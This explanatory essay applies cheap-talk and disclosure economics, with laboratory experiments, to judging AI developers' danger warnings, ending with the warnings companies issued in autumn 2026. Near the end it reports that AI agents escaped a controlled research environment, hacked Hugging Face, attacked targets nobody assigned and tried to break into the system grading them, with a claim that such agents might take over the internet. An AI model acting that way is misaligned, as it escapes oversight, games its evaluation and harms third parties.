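If an honest developer with the most dangerous kind of model says "high", the public's estimate is 0.7 and the developer's loss today is 0.09. The public will then suspect it of alarmism, so if next year's model is also at 1, its warning will produce an estimate of only 0.59. This adds 0.056 to its expected loss next year. If it says "medium" today, its loss is 0.25, but next year the public will believe whatever it says. Saying "medium" therefore increases today's loss by 0.16 and reduces next year's expected loss by 0.056, so the developer says "medium"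 if next year's decision matters more than about 2.9 times as much as today's. An honest developer with a harmless model faces the same choice in reverse and also says "medium".

The shading continues until every honest developer says "medium" about every model. As honest developers abandon "high", a larger share of those still saying it are alarmists. The word then moves the estimate less and harms the speaker's reputation more, so the remaining honest developers stop using it too. In the end, the estimate is 0.5 whichever of the three words a developer uses, so a measured statement from a company that fears both labels is no evidence that the danger is moderate.

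The public can gain from this. Its loss today rises from 0.133 to 0.167, but the one-way developers reveal themselves by using the extreme words, so next year's loss falls from 0.106 to 0.083. At the stakes that make honest developers shade their statements, the later reduction outweighs the earlier increase. Morris calls the benefit of learning who is biased the "sorting effect" and weighs it against the information lost when honest advisers hold back. Concern for reputation can also lead biased advisers to give better advice.

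The gain in the example depends on the one-way developers being impatient. Once all three words lead to the same estimate, a one-way developer that cared even slightly about next year would also say "medium". The public would then learn nothing today about the danger or the motives, and next year's loss would be 0.133.

### Endless statements about the same danger

A company could keep reporting on one question, such as whether a type of model is dangerous, without listeners ever learning the answer or the company's motives. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) shows that this can happen even with infinitely many messages, although one might expect errors to average out over a longer record. In its model, a speaker receives a stream of private test results, each 75 per cent accurate, and sends a message after each one. The listeners reason perfectly but never see the truth directly.

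An honest developer would warn of danger 75 per cent of the time if its models are dangerous and 25 per cent of the time if they are safe. A one-way alarmist can ignore its results and issue warnings at random 75 per cent of the time. A public that hears warnings at that rate cannot tell an honest developer with dangerous models from an alarmist with safe ones. If it began with even odds on both the danger and the developer's honesty, it ends up two thirds sure of the danger and only one third sure that the developer is honest, however long it listens.

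In this case reassurance is still conclusive, because only an honest developer would warn as rarely as 25 per cent of the time. It is no longer conclusive once the public also suspects that the developer may always want to reassure, because such a developer can imitate the lower rate in the same way. If half of developers are honest and a quarter belong to each of the other two kinds, the public can never be more than 75 per cent sure in either direction.

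Cheng and Hsiaw also consider a speaker who wants the listeners to be wrong and reverses every report. If 75 per cent of the reports are warnings, they could then mean danger from an honest speaker or safety from a hostile one. Listeners who trust the speaker become more worried and those who distrust it become less worried, although both groups have heard the same reports and reasoned correctly. If no possible speaker is honest, listeners can learn nothing from the reports.

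A policymaker who doubts the speaker may prefer to allow only one message, or none, because a dishonest speaker can pass as honest more convincingly over a long series of messages. Concern for reputation can deter this pretense, but with some kinds of speaker it leaves only messages that carry no information.

In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Horner and Onuchic (2026) study audiences that face competing sources of uncertain reliability. They find that listeners with more precise information of their own are more likely to identify the real expert and learn the truth. A regulator that understands AI well could therefore learn a good deal from rival companies' statements, even if most of the public learns nothing from them.

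## Test results that can be checked, and second speakers

Every statement discussed so far has been cheap talk, which a developer could make about any model. If outsiders can check a test result, however, the developer can withhold its score but cannot publish a false one. The public usually gains from knowing which way the developer leans when the evidence can be checked in this way, but often loses from knowing it when the developer offers only cheap talk.

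### Why silence is bad news when the lean is known

Suppose the public knows that a developer leans toward alarm and has a score that measures the danger exactly. If the developer publishes the score, the public adopts it as its estimate. Otherwise, the public's estimate is the average score of all the developers that would stay silent in its place. A developer whose score is above that average would rather publish, because it wants the estimate to be above the truth and silence would put it below. No silent developer can therefore have a score above the silent group's average, so they must all have the same score, and the public can infer that score from the silence.

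Economists call this unravelling. Mezzetti (2020), in *Manipulative Disclosure*, traces the argument to work by Grossman, Hart and Milgrom around 1980, and shows that the public needs to know which way the developer leans, but not how far. If an alarm-leaning developer reports a score "between 0.4 and 0.6", the public assumes 0.4, so the developer gains nothing by being vague.

Checkable results therefore make the biggest difference with developers that are least useful when they can only talk. A developer with a known lean of 0.25, or a known one-way alarmist, can convey nothing by talking. But if it has a checkable score and the public knows it does, the public learns the exact danger.

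### Vague reports that suit both kinds of developer

Unravelling depends on the public knowing which news the developer would want to hide. Suppose the lean is 0.1 but equally likely to go either way, and a developer reports a score "between 0.4 and 0.6". The report could come from an alarm-leaning developer with a score of 0.4 or a reassurance-leaning developer with a score of 0.6. The public estimates the score at 0.5, which is 0.1 above the first developer's score and 0.1 below the second's, as each wants.

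Mezzetti calls this full manipulation and proves that some developers achieve it in every equilibrium. Exact reporting breaks down because no public response removes the temptation to be vague. Suppose every developer published its exact score except one, which reported "between 0.4 and 0.5". If the public responded with an estimate of 0.5, an alarm-leaning developer with a score of 0.4 would get what it wanted, as would a reassurance-leaning developer with a score of 0.5 if the estimate were 0.4. Any estimate in between would suit both developers better than the truth.

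In the middle of the scale, the evidence does not help the public, because the developer can make it less precise. The public's estimate is still wrong by 0.1, as it was under cheap talk with even odds and unlimited statements. Manipulation is harder near the ends of the scale, and a developer that leans toward alarm and has the most dangerous possible model publishes the model's score.

When the possible lean is larger in one direction than the other, one kind of developer has less room to shift the estimate. In Mezzetti's main example, every lean within a range is equally likely. Suppose the range runs from 0.12 toward reassurance to 0.2 toward alarm. Away from the ends of the scale, all reassurance-leaning developers get the estimate they want, as do alarm-leaning developers with leans of up to 0.04. Developers with larger leans toward alarm can push the estimate only 0.04 above the true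 score. To get an estimate of 0.5, developers report a score "between 0.46 and 0.62". A strongly alarm-leaning developer with a score of 0.46 would like a higher estimate, but every report that would produce one excludes 0.46, so the developer cannot truthfully make it.

The public's average error in this example is 0.045. If the range were equally wide but balanced, from 0.16 toward reassurance to 0.16 toward alarm, the average error would be 0.08 and every developer would get what it wanted. Balanced suspicion, which helped the public under cheap talk, therefore helps only the developer here. The published version, Mezzetti (2025), extends the pattern to leans that are not evenly spread. Developers on the less likely side fully manipulate the public, while only some of those on the other side do.

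### A danger test with a missing score

Real developers may have no score to publish, because the test failed or they never ran it. Li and Liu add this possibility and rule out vague reports, so a developer either publishes its exact score or says nothing. The public cannot tell whether a silent developer is hiding a score or has none.

Suppose each developer has a lean of 0.1, equally likely in either direction, and four developers in five have a score. By symmetry, the public estimates 0.5 when a developer is silent. An alarm-leaning developer with a score of 0.35 wants the public to estimate 0.45. Silence would make the estimate 0.05 too high and publishing would make it 0.1 too low, so the developer stays silent. With a score of 0.2 it wants an estimate of 0.3, and it publishes because silence would make the estimate 0.2 too high. It also publishes any score above 0.5, since silence would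 lower the estimate. It therefore withholds scores between 0.3 and 0.5, while a reassurance-leaning developer withholds scores between 0.5 and 0.7. Both publish extreme results and withhold only results near the expected level.

The public hears nothing from 36 per cent of developers. More than half of these have no score, and the rest hide theirs. The public's loss is 0.0188, of which 0.0167 comes from the missing scores and 0.0021 from the hidden ones.

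Suppose developers must reveal which way they lean. When an alarm-leaning developer reports no score, the public is now more suspicious and lowers its estimate of the danger to 0.42. The developer responds by withholding scores between 0.22 and 0.42, a range as wide as before. The public learns no more from developers that have scores, and it now misjudges the danger for those that have none, which still averages 0.5.

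| Lean, equally likely in either direction | Estimate after silence, direction hidden | Estimate after silence, direction revealed | Public's loss, direction hidden | Public's loss, direction revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.42 or 0.58 | 0.0188 | 0.0201 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.31 or 0.69 | 0.0337 | 0.0318 |
| One-way | 0.50 | 0.31 or 0.69 | 0.0500 | 0.0318 |

Revealing the direction starts to help at a lean of about 0.19. At that point the range of hidden scores has reached the end of the scale, so it shrinks instead of shifting further. An alarm-leaning developer with a lean of 0.2 hides scores between 0.1 and 0.5 if the public doesn't know its direction, but only scores below 0.31 if the public knows it.

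The threshold also depends on how many developers have a score. If only half do, forcing developers to disclose their interests does harm up to a lean of about 0.23. It always helps if they all have one, because unravelling is then complete. A government that made every developer run the test would therefore gain more from forced disclosure. Mezzetti points to a similar measure in medicine, where several leading journals refused to publish company-sponsored drug research unless the researchers had registered the study in a public database at the start. Registration lets readers know that a result should exist.

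The rule against vague reports also matters. If every developer has a score and a lean of 0.1 in an unknown direction, the public's loss is 0.0027 when developers must publish their exact score or nothing. When they may publish a range instead, the loss is about 0.01 over the middle of the scale.

Which results a developer hides also depends on how much the outcome it wants changes with the facts. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2018), in *A Model of Voluntary Managerial Disclosure*, find that managers disclose extreme news and suppress moderate news if their preferred share price rises with the firm's real value about as fast as investors would want. Managers whose preferred price hardly depends on the firm's real value disclose moderate news and suppress extreme news. An AI company that wanted the same moderate regulation whatever it built would resemble this second group, and would hide its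 most alarming and most reassuring scores.

### Whether the developer runs the test

A developer also chooses how much to find out. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2021) studies a seller that may gain or lose from a sale, while the buyer does not know which. Silence may hide good news about a product the seller would rather not sell, or bad news about one it wants to sell. If the buyer can see the seller's motive, the seller reveals more of what it knows but has less reason to learn anything. The seller values information partly because it can publish selectively to steer buyers toward more profitable products, and it loses that advantage once buyers know which products those are.

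A developer that gained from alarm about some models and from reassurance about others would be in a similar position. If it had to reveal its interest in each model, it might test less thoroughly. Onuchic also considers a seller that commits to a publication policy before seeing any results. Revealing its motives can make that seller publish less, depending on how buyers respond to good and bad news. Revealing motives is therefore safest where someone else decides which tests the developer must run.

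### A second source with its own evidence

Suppose an outside evaluator also tests the AI system. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, study how a second source changes the first one's willingness to publish. In their model, the system is either dangerous or safe, and each source may have a test result that gives a probability of danger. The sources run separate tests with independent errors, and each wants the public's estimate of that probability to be as high or as low as possible. If publishing and hiding are both free, the evaluator does not change what the developer publishes.

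This changes if publishing or hiding a result has a cost. Publishing may require legal review or give away commercial secrets. Hiding a result may lead to punishment, as when US regulators fined Honda $70 million in 2015 for failing to report death and injury claims. Only the difference between the two costs matters in the model.

Suppose publishing is enough of a burden that a developer does it only if it would move the public's estimate of the danger by more than 0.05 in the direction the developer favors. Suppose also that the two motives are equally likely and that the public's estimate after silence is 0.5. Without an evaluator, an alarm-leaning developer publishes results above 0.55 and a reassurance-leaning one publishes results below 0.45. With an evaluator, an alarm-leaning developer whose result is 0.55 expects the evaluator's evidence to raise the public's estimate on average,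 because it believes the danger is more likely than the public does. Publishing would then add less than 0.05, so the developer stays silent. A reassurance-leaning developer whose result is 0.45 also stays silent, because it expects the evaluator to lower the estimate. Both kinds of developer therefore publish less than they would without the evaluator.

If hiding lowers the developer's payoff by 0.05 instead, an alarm-leaning developer publishes everything above 0.45. At that threshold it is less worried than the public would be after silence, so it expects the evaluator's evidence to lower the public's estimate, which makes silence less attractive. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the other kind of developer, so both publish more.

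This is why whether publishing or hiding is costly matters more than which way the developer leans. The two kinds of developer expect the public's estimate to move in opposite directions, but each expects a move in its own favour when publishing is costly and a move against it when hiding is costly. If the evaluator were certain to settle the question, neither kind would pay to publish or hide anything.

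A second source can leave the public worse off. In an example from Kartik and colleagues where publication is costly, the public's loss is 0.186 with one source and 0.190 with two that are known to lean in opposite directions. Each of the two publishes only its most favourable result, whereas a single source would publish its two most favourable. A regulator could avoid this by making concealment more expensive than publication before adding evaluators.

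The direction of the evaluator's lean matters again if the evaluator sees the developer's own score instead of running a separate test. Suppose each source has the score with a probability of 0.8 in the earlier danger test, where the lean is 0.1 in an unknown direction and there are no costs. Adding an evaluator who shares the developer's lean lowers the public's loss from 0.0188 to 0.0059, but only because somebody is now more likely to have the score. The evaluator hides every score that the developer would hide. An evaluator with the opposite lean lowers the loss further, to 0.0042, because each source publishes what the other would withhold. If both were certain to have the score, the loss would be 0.0027 with a shared lean, the same as with the developer alone, and zero with opposed leans.

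### A second opinion without evidence

The classic result for speakers who cannot prove their claims comes from *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001), in which a listener consults two experts in turn. Consulting both always helps if their biases are opposed and never helps if they point the same way. With opposed biases, an extended debate that allows rebuttal can even reveal the whole truth. An expert who leans towards alarm has to be careful about exaggerating if the next speaker will gladly contradict it, whereas a fellow alarmist would let the exaggeration stand.

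Less encouragingly, Karakoç (2022) finds in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases* that a listener who is worried enough about extremely biased experts may do better to consult one expert than two. In the model, both experts are only partly informed, and each privately knows whether its own bias is moderate or extreme.

The results differ partly because the listener can learn more from a contradiction in some settings than in others. In Krishna and Morgan's model, the listener knows which way each expert leans and can take that into account when judging an objection. If the leans are private and the experts are only partly informed, a disagreement might come from either expert's bias or from an honest difference in what they know.

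Adding a second speaker can also bring back the exaggeration that disappeared when the public did not know which way the developer leaned. Suppose a developer and an evaluator both know the exact danger. Each is equally likely to lean up or down by 0.1, independently of the other, and knows only its own lean. If the developer spoke alone, it would ask for the estimate it wanted, and the public's loss in the middle of the scale would be 0.01.

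Suppose the developer and the evaluator speak at the same time, and the public averages the estimates they ask for. An alarm-leaning developer with a model at 0.4 wants the public's estimate to be 0.5. It expects the evaluator to ask for 0.4 on average, and its own request counts for only half, so it asks for 0.6 to bring the average to 0.5. The evaluator reasons the same way, so each exaggerates by twice its lean.

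Averaging the two requests is still the best the public can do. If the requests differ, the speakers lean in opposite directions and the average is exactly right. If they match, the truth is equally likely to be 0.2 above or 0.2 below them, so the average is off by 0.2. The public's loss is therefore 0.02, double what it would be with one speaker.

There are better equilibria, such as one in which both speakers tell the truth because the public would respond to any disagreement by adopting an estimate that neither of them wants. But the public would have no good reason to believe that estimate, and it would be simpler to ignore one of the speakers.

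Consulting speakers one at a time and stopping when satisfied does not necessarily help either. Thordal-Le Quement's *The (Human) Sampler's Curses* studies experts who are either unbiased or want the highest possible decision. Biased experts imitate unbiased ones to discourage the listener from asking anyone else. The listener can end up worse off when more experts are available, when experts are more trustworthy, or when consulting them becomes cheaper.

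### Outside evaluators and rival developers

An outside evaluator could come to share the developer's lean, for example if it depended on the developer for access or income, or if both would gain from the same rules. Suppose both know they share a lean of 0.1, and the public knows this but not the lean's direction. Neither needs to exaggerate to offset the other, so both make the request that either would have made alone. The public's loss is 0.01, the same as if only one had spoken, and the agreement between the two adds no information about the danger.

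An evaluator that leans the same way as the developer is still useful if it runs tests that the developer did not, because it may have scores that the public would otherwise lack. But it will hide the same middling scores as the developer. To see those, the public needs an evaluator that has no lean or leans the other way, or a rule that the evaluator must publish every score.

A rival developer's bias may be easier to guess, because a company competing for the same customers probably wants the other company's model to look dangerous. Its unsupported warnings then give at best a rough idea of the danger, and they are worthless if it would issue them whatever the facts. Test results that others can check are much more useful. If the public knows that the rival has tested the model thoroughly, people can take the rival's silence as a sign that the tests found little.

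That inference weakens if the rival sells a similar model. Publishing a dangerous result might then damage the rival's own business as well as its competitor's, and the public would again not know which results the rival would rather hide.

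## What laboratory experiments show

The theory assumes that both sides work out each other's incentives and respond optimally. Since the 1990s, economists have tested this by paying people to play the game. One player, the sender, sees a number that the receiver cannot see and sends a message about it. The receiver then chooses a number. The receiver earns most by matching the true number, while the sender earns most if the receiver chooses a number somewhat above it. The sender represents the developer and the receiver represents the public, and the experimenter sets the sender's lean through the payments.

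### One sender with a known lean

Cai and Wang (2003) drew the number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and let the receiver choose any whole number from 1 to 9. Their working paper, *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, became Cai and Wang (2006). The three main sessions had 28, 32 and 32 participants, mostly UCLA undergraduates, and produced 1,110 observations. Players changed partners every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

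The sender's lean was 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4, and both players knew it. Five numbers spaced two apart cover a scale about ten long, so these leans are roughly equal to a b of 0.05, 0.12, 0.2 and 0.4. In theory, full honesty is possible at the smallest lean and no communication is possible at the largest.

| Sender's lean | Correlation of number and message: predicted, actual | Correlation of number and receiver's choice: predicted, actual | Receiver's average points: predicted, actual |
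|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.88 | 110.0, 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.83 | 95.4, 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.62 | 87.4, 83.7 |
| 4 | 0.00, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.21 | 71.6, 65.8 |

Senders' messages revealed less as the lean grew, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. But at every lean above the smallest, the messages revealed more than the most informative equilibrium allows, which economists call overcommunication.

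The receivers did not benefit from the extra information in the messages. At leans of 1.2 and 2, their choices followed the true number slightly less closely than the theory predicts. At a lean of 4, they averaged 65.8 points, but would have averaged 71.6 if they had ignored the sender and chosen 5 every time. The senders scored 7.4 points more than predicted. *A Laboratory Test of the No-Policy-Bias Implication of the Crawford-Sobel Game*, which re-examines the experiment, reports that every version produced a bias in the receivers' final choices. This bias is a more serious failure of the theory than the extra information, because in equilibrium a sender with a known lean cannot shift the receiver's average choice.

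When senders with a lean of 4 said "5", the true number was 1 in 44 per cent of cases and 5 in 29 per cent. Many senders had evidently added 4 to the truth to ask for the choice they wanted, while others had told the truth. The true number averaged 3.25, so a receiver who believed the message would have chosen too high on average, and one who subtracted the full lean would have chosen too low.

Cai and Wang sorted players by how many steps ahead they seemed to think. The simplest senders tell the truth, and the simplest receivers believe them. Senders who think one step further add their lean to the truth, and receivers who do so subtract it from the message. About three quarters of the players fitted one of these types or a more sophisticated one. Cai and Wang found no clear learning effect over 31 rounds.

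Later work supports the general pattern. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* sums up 25 years of experiments, in which messages carried less information as the sender's and receiver's interests diverged, but there was little or no sign of the partitions that the theory predicts. *Cheap Talk Games*, a replication with Taiwanese participants, again found overcommunication in a game with five numbers, though play came closer to equilibrium in a simpler game with three.

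Whether AI companies would overcommunicate too depends on why students do. If students do it because they dislike lying, some company spokespeople may do the same. If students don't think far enough ahead, a company with lawyers and a communications department may behave more as the theory predicts. *Preferences vs. strategic thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) compared the two explanations and found that most truthful behaviour in the strategic game was a best response to what the senders believed about the other side. This favours the second explanation, so it is risky to count on professionals being as candid.

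### An adviser whose neutrality the client cannot see

Chung and Harbaugh (2019), in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, hid the adviser's motive in some rounds. In their game, the adviser is a consultant who knows which of two projects, A or B, is worth $10 to a client and which is worth nothing. The consultant recommends one, and the client can accept or take an outside offer worth $0 to $10, which only the client can see. The consultant earns nothing if the client takes the outside offer.

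Chung and Harbaugh ran four sessions with 20 business students each. In their experiment, a neutral consultant earns $8 whichever project the client chooses, and a biased one earns $10 if the client chooses A and $5 if the client chooses B. The students played ten rounds with a consultant they knew to be neutral, then ten with one they knew to be biased, then ten in which the consultant was equally likely to be either and the client could not tell which. The results below come from the last five rounds of each set.

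The last two columns also show how often a client should have accepted the recommendation. A recommendation that is right 68 per cent of the time is worth $6.80 on average, so a client who is indifferent to risk should prefer it to 68 per cent of the outside offers. The study's formula gives the other rates the same way.

| Consultant | Recommended A when B was better | Recommended B when A was better | Advice for A: accepted, should have accepted | Advice for B: accepted, should have accepted |
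|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be neutral | 11% | 10% | 81%, 89% | 76%, 90% |
| Known to favour A | 41% | 13% | 45%, 68% | 77%, 82% |
| Favours A, motive hidden | 56% | 19% | 52%, 66% | 72%, 66% |
| Neutral, motive hidden | 13% | 51% | 52%, 66% | 72%, 66% |

The last two rows share their acceptance rates because the client could not tell these consultants apart.

When clients knew about the bias, they discounted advice for A far more than they should have. Cai and Wang's receivers did the opposite at the largest lean. Clients still gained by listening, averaging $27.42 over the four parts of the experiment, compared with $20 if they had always taken the outside offer and $30.06 if they had responded perfectly.

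The neutral consultants changed their behaviour most. When clients could not see that they were neutral, they recommended B in half of the cases where A was better, because recommending A made them look biased and the client might walk away. They learned to do this over the rounds. Clients did not come to expect it, and they accepted advice for B more often than they should have, especially in later rounds. Four sessions are too few to establish whether clients in general overlook this kind of distortion.

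The incentive resembles the one that leads Morris's honest adviser to hold back warnings, but here it works immediately rather than through future reputation. Chung and Harbaugh's neutral consultant differs from an honest developer because it badly wants the client to pick a project, though it has no stake in which one, and it loses nothing if the choice is wrong.

Recommendations were right about 66 per cent of the time when the motive was hidden, according to the figures in the table. If clients had known the motive, the average across neutral and biased consultants would have been about 81 per cent. Part of this gap may come from the order of play because, as Chung and Harbaugh acknowledge, the biased consultants had already practised lying for ten rounds when their motive became hidden. Consultants were still more truthful than pure self-interest implies. If they had no reluctance to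 lie, the theory predicts that their recommendations would be worthless, whether clients knew of a bias of this size or the motive was hidden.

The last set of rounds showed that advisers can distort their advice even when everyone knows they are neutral. Chung and Harbaugh cut the value of B to $5 when it was the better project, so clients favoured A from the start. Consultants then recommended A in 62 per cent of the cases where B was better, but recommended B in only 3 per cent of the cases where A was better.

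### Two senders who pull in opposite directions

In *Lying Aversion, Lobbying, and Context in a Strategic Communication Experiment*, Minozzi and Woon (2012) had two senders compete for one receiver's attention. All three knew that one sender wanted the receiver to choose a number below the true one and the other wanted a number above it. The true number lay between −100 and 100. Each sender's lean could be as large as 50, and only that sender knew its size. The players, mostly Pittsburgh undergraduates, played 24 to 32 rounds in new random groups.

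Receivers chose numbers close to the average of the two messages. Senders exaggerated more in later rounds, and neither their own leans nor their past experience explained by how much. Because the two senders' leans were rarely the same size, their exaggerations did not fully cancel out, and receivers became worse off over time.

Exaggeration would grow because each sender has an incentive to outdo the other. If the low sender expects the high sender to overshoot by some amount, it must undershoot by that amount plus twice its own lean to get the average it wants. The leans average 25, so each sender tries to outdo the other by about 50, and only reluctance to lie and the limits of the message scale stop this. Two speakers who might each lean either way would not escalate like this, because each would expect the other to be right on average.

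In some sessions, Minozzi and Woon called the senders lobbyists and told players that lobbyists might not find it in their interest to tell the truth. Once the analysis controlled for past play, these senders at first gave more weight to their own leans than senders with neutral labels did. The difference disappeared by the last round, which suggests that experience of competition mattered more than the label.

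Minozzi and Woon (2016) also report that when two senders each had private preferences, they exaggerated more over time and their messages became less informative. The senders knew they had to exaggerate, but they adjusted less to their own preferences and to their opponents' past behaviour than would have earned them the most.

Minozzi and Woon (2019), in *The limited value of a second opinion*, tested Krishna and Morgan's more hopeful theory of opposed experts. Their senders spoke in turn, with biases that varied in size and direction. Receivers did no better with two senders than with one, whether the biases matched or conflicted, but in every case they learned more than the theory predicts. Minozzi and Woon attribute this to senders who exaggerated in a simple way and receivers who recognised and corrected for the exaggeration. A second sender had less to add because the first had already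 revealed so much.

### Disclosure in the laboratory

Chung and Harbaugh's results favour disclosure, but earlier experiments gave reason to doubt that disclosure helps. Chung and Harbaugh report that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in 2005 that people do not fully discount advice from an expert whose bias they know. Experts also lied more when their bias was disclosed, perhaps because admitting to a bias makes an adviser feel freer to exaggerate. In an earlier version of their paper, Chung and Harbaugh (2017) describe previous results on transparency as mostly negative.

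In Li and Madarasz's theory, the listener discounts correctly, and disclosure hurts because the adviser's language is coarse. If that is the problem, listeners' estimates should be right on average but follow the facts only loosely. If listeners instead discount too little, their estimates should shift toward what the adviser wants. Evidence that listeners discount too little therefore does not confirm Li and Madarasz's theory, even though both problems count against disclosure.

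Chung and Harbaugh's experiment does not refute that theory either. Their biased consultant always earns more from project A, whichever project is better, and so resembles a one-way developer more than one with a moderate lean. The theory also favours disclosure for one-way developers.

When two biases are equally likely, their game gives the opposite answer to the one for moderate leans. Suppose half of the consultants earned $9 for A and $6 for B, the other half earned the reverse, and nobody minded lying. If clients knew which project paid their consultant more, the advice would be right 75 per cent of the time. Without that knowledge, clients would trust both recommendations equally, so every consultant would recommend whichever project paid them more and the advice would be worthless. Chung and Harbaugh note that their analysis extends to experts biased toward different options, but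 they did not run that version.

### A test of the balanced-odds result

No experiment appears to have hidden which way a sender leaned while keeping fixed how strongly the sender leaned. Chung and Harbaugh hid whether the consultant was biased, and Minozzi and Woon hid how strongly each sender leaned but not which way. The prediction that balanced, moderate leans improve communication therefore remains untested.

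A fairly simple experiment could test how much a receiver learns from a sender without knowing which way the sender leans. A computer draws a number from 0 to 100, and a coin toss decides whether the sender earns most when the receiver's choice is 10 above that number or 10 below it, a lean of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The receiver earns most by choosing the number itself. Each player loses money in proportion to the squared distance between the receiver's choice and that player's target. In one treatment both players see the coin toss, and in the other only the sender does. In both, the sender can say only "low" or "high", and must name in advance the cut-off above which it will say "high". In two further treatments, the sender can send any number.

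| Prediction at b = 0.1 | Both know the direction | Only the sender knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of a sender who leans up | 30 | 40 |
| Cut-off of a sender who leans down | 70 | 60 |
| Receiver's choice after "low" | 15 or 35 | 26 |
| Receiver's choice after "high" | 65 or 85 | 74 |
| Receiver's average squared error, two words | 308 | 257 |
| Receiver's average squared error, any number | 308 | 87 |

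With two words, the treatments should look alike at first. A sender who leans up and expects the receiver to choose 25 after "low" and 75 after "high" will set a cut-off of 40 in either treatment. If the receiver knows the direction, the best replies to that cut-off are 20 and 70. The sender then lowers the cut-off to 35, and further adjustments bring it to 32.5 and eventually to 30. If the receiver does not know the direction, the best replies are 26 and 74. Their midpoint is still 50, so the sender has no reason to change the cut-off.

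The benefit of hiding the direction depends on this adjustment. If senders with a known lean used a cut-off of 40, a receiver who responded correctly would have an average squared error of 233, less than the 257 in the hidden treatment. Hiding the direction helps only once the cut-off used by senders with a known lean falls below 36 (or rises above 64 if they lean down). Since Cai and Wang found no clear learning in 31 rounds, the experiment would need many rounds, or players who already understood the game.

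The predicted benefit of hiding the direction of a sender's lean is much larger when senders can choose any number, but overcommunication could reverse it. If a sender known to lean up always adds 10 and the receiver always subtracts 10, the receiver learns the exact truth. Receivers in Minozzi and Woon's 2019 experiment seem to have done something like this. When the direction is hidden, a receiver cannot make that correction in the middle of the scale, and taking the sender's number at face value there will be wrong by 10 whichever way the sender leans.

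In theory, senders in the middle of the scale should also add their lean to the truth when the direction is hidden. Players should therefore find that equilibrium easily, and the result would depend mainly on how senders behave when the receiver knows their lean. Hiding the direction helps if those senders exaggerate more and more and receivers lose track of how much, but it hurts if they keep adding the same 10. The experimenters should record how much senders add in each round as well as how much receivers earn.

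The same design could test the reversal that the theory predicts for one-way developers. A computer would play half of the senders and always report the truth. In one treatment, the other senders would earn more the higher the receiver's choice. In a second, they would be equally likely to earn more from a higher or a lower choice. The theory predicts an average squared error of 572 in the first treatment, where receivers need to suspect only exaggeration, and 670 in the second, where they must also suspect understatement.

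## What AI developers have said and what they stood to gain

In an experiment, the researcher can set which way a sender leans, but outsiders have to judge an AI developer's lean from what the company has said, what it could gain by saying it, and what it has given up. They had plenty of evidence in the autumn of 2026, because the companies building the most advanced AI began asking governments to slow them down.

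### The warnings of autumn 2026

In June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for a coordinated slowdown. The warnings became more urgent after July, when models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. In early September, OpenAI rejected the idea of "racing forward at all costs", as Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack might be able to take over the internet.

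The same companies spoke again on 30 November, and *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists what each asked for. Amodei wanted mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, government power to block training or releases, and a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model may help build the next. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wanted shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact, and Microsoft's head of AI said there was no way forward without regulation.

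Agreement among so many rivals is weaker evidence than it looks. Limits that bound all the leading companies equally could suit all of them, and two speakers who lean the same way add nothing to each other's claims unless they have separate evidence.

ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, asked what the companies had to gain from their warnings. Both were preparing to sell shares while investors were nervous, and the US midterm elections were weeks away. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the reporter that the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had just paused training its most advanced models.

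In the same story, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, suggested another motive, which is that talk of human extinction draws attention away from what AI already does in surveillance and war. This motive doesn't fit on a single danger scale, because a company could exaggerate a distant danger and play down a present one. It is closer to the game by Lipnowski and Ravid in which a developer prefers one kind of rule to another, whichever danger is real.

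### Danger as a sales pitch

In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues that AI companies have spent so much that they can succeed only if people use AI in nearly every part of their lives, which people will do only if the technology seems extraordinary. Warnings that AI could end civilisation make it seem supremely powerful, and so easily capable of everyday tasks such as answering emails. Serazio does not accuse anybody of lying. He thinks a warning can be true and still work as an advertisement, whether or not its author intends it. His argument describes the developer's lean but leaves the danger level open.

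If the warnings were mainly advertising, one would expect them to dwell on how capable the models are. Amodei's essay does some of this, but its main example is of disobedience. The agents in the Hugging Face attack went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that was grading them. A business that wants an AI agent to manage its accounts will not find this attractive. Investors may see it differently, since they can pay for the capability now and hope that engineers will fix the disobedience later. The argument that the warnings are advertising is therefore stronger for the share sale than for the product.

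Another commercial motive is to cut spending. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. If investors are tired of that race, a slowdown that everybody joins would save money, and a warning would justify it. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that the company asking for a slower race was winning it and preparing a share sale.

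This means Anthropic would lose little from the request if its rivals agreed to it. The warning could still be true, and a company that wanted only to save money could have asked for less. Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators about the same access as employees, regardless of what its rivals did.

### Rules that shut out rivals

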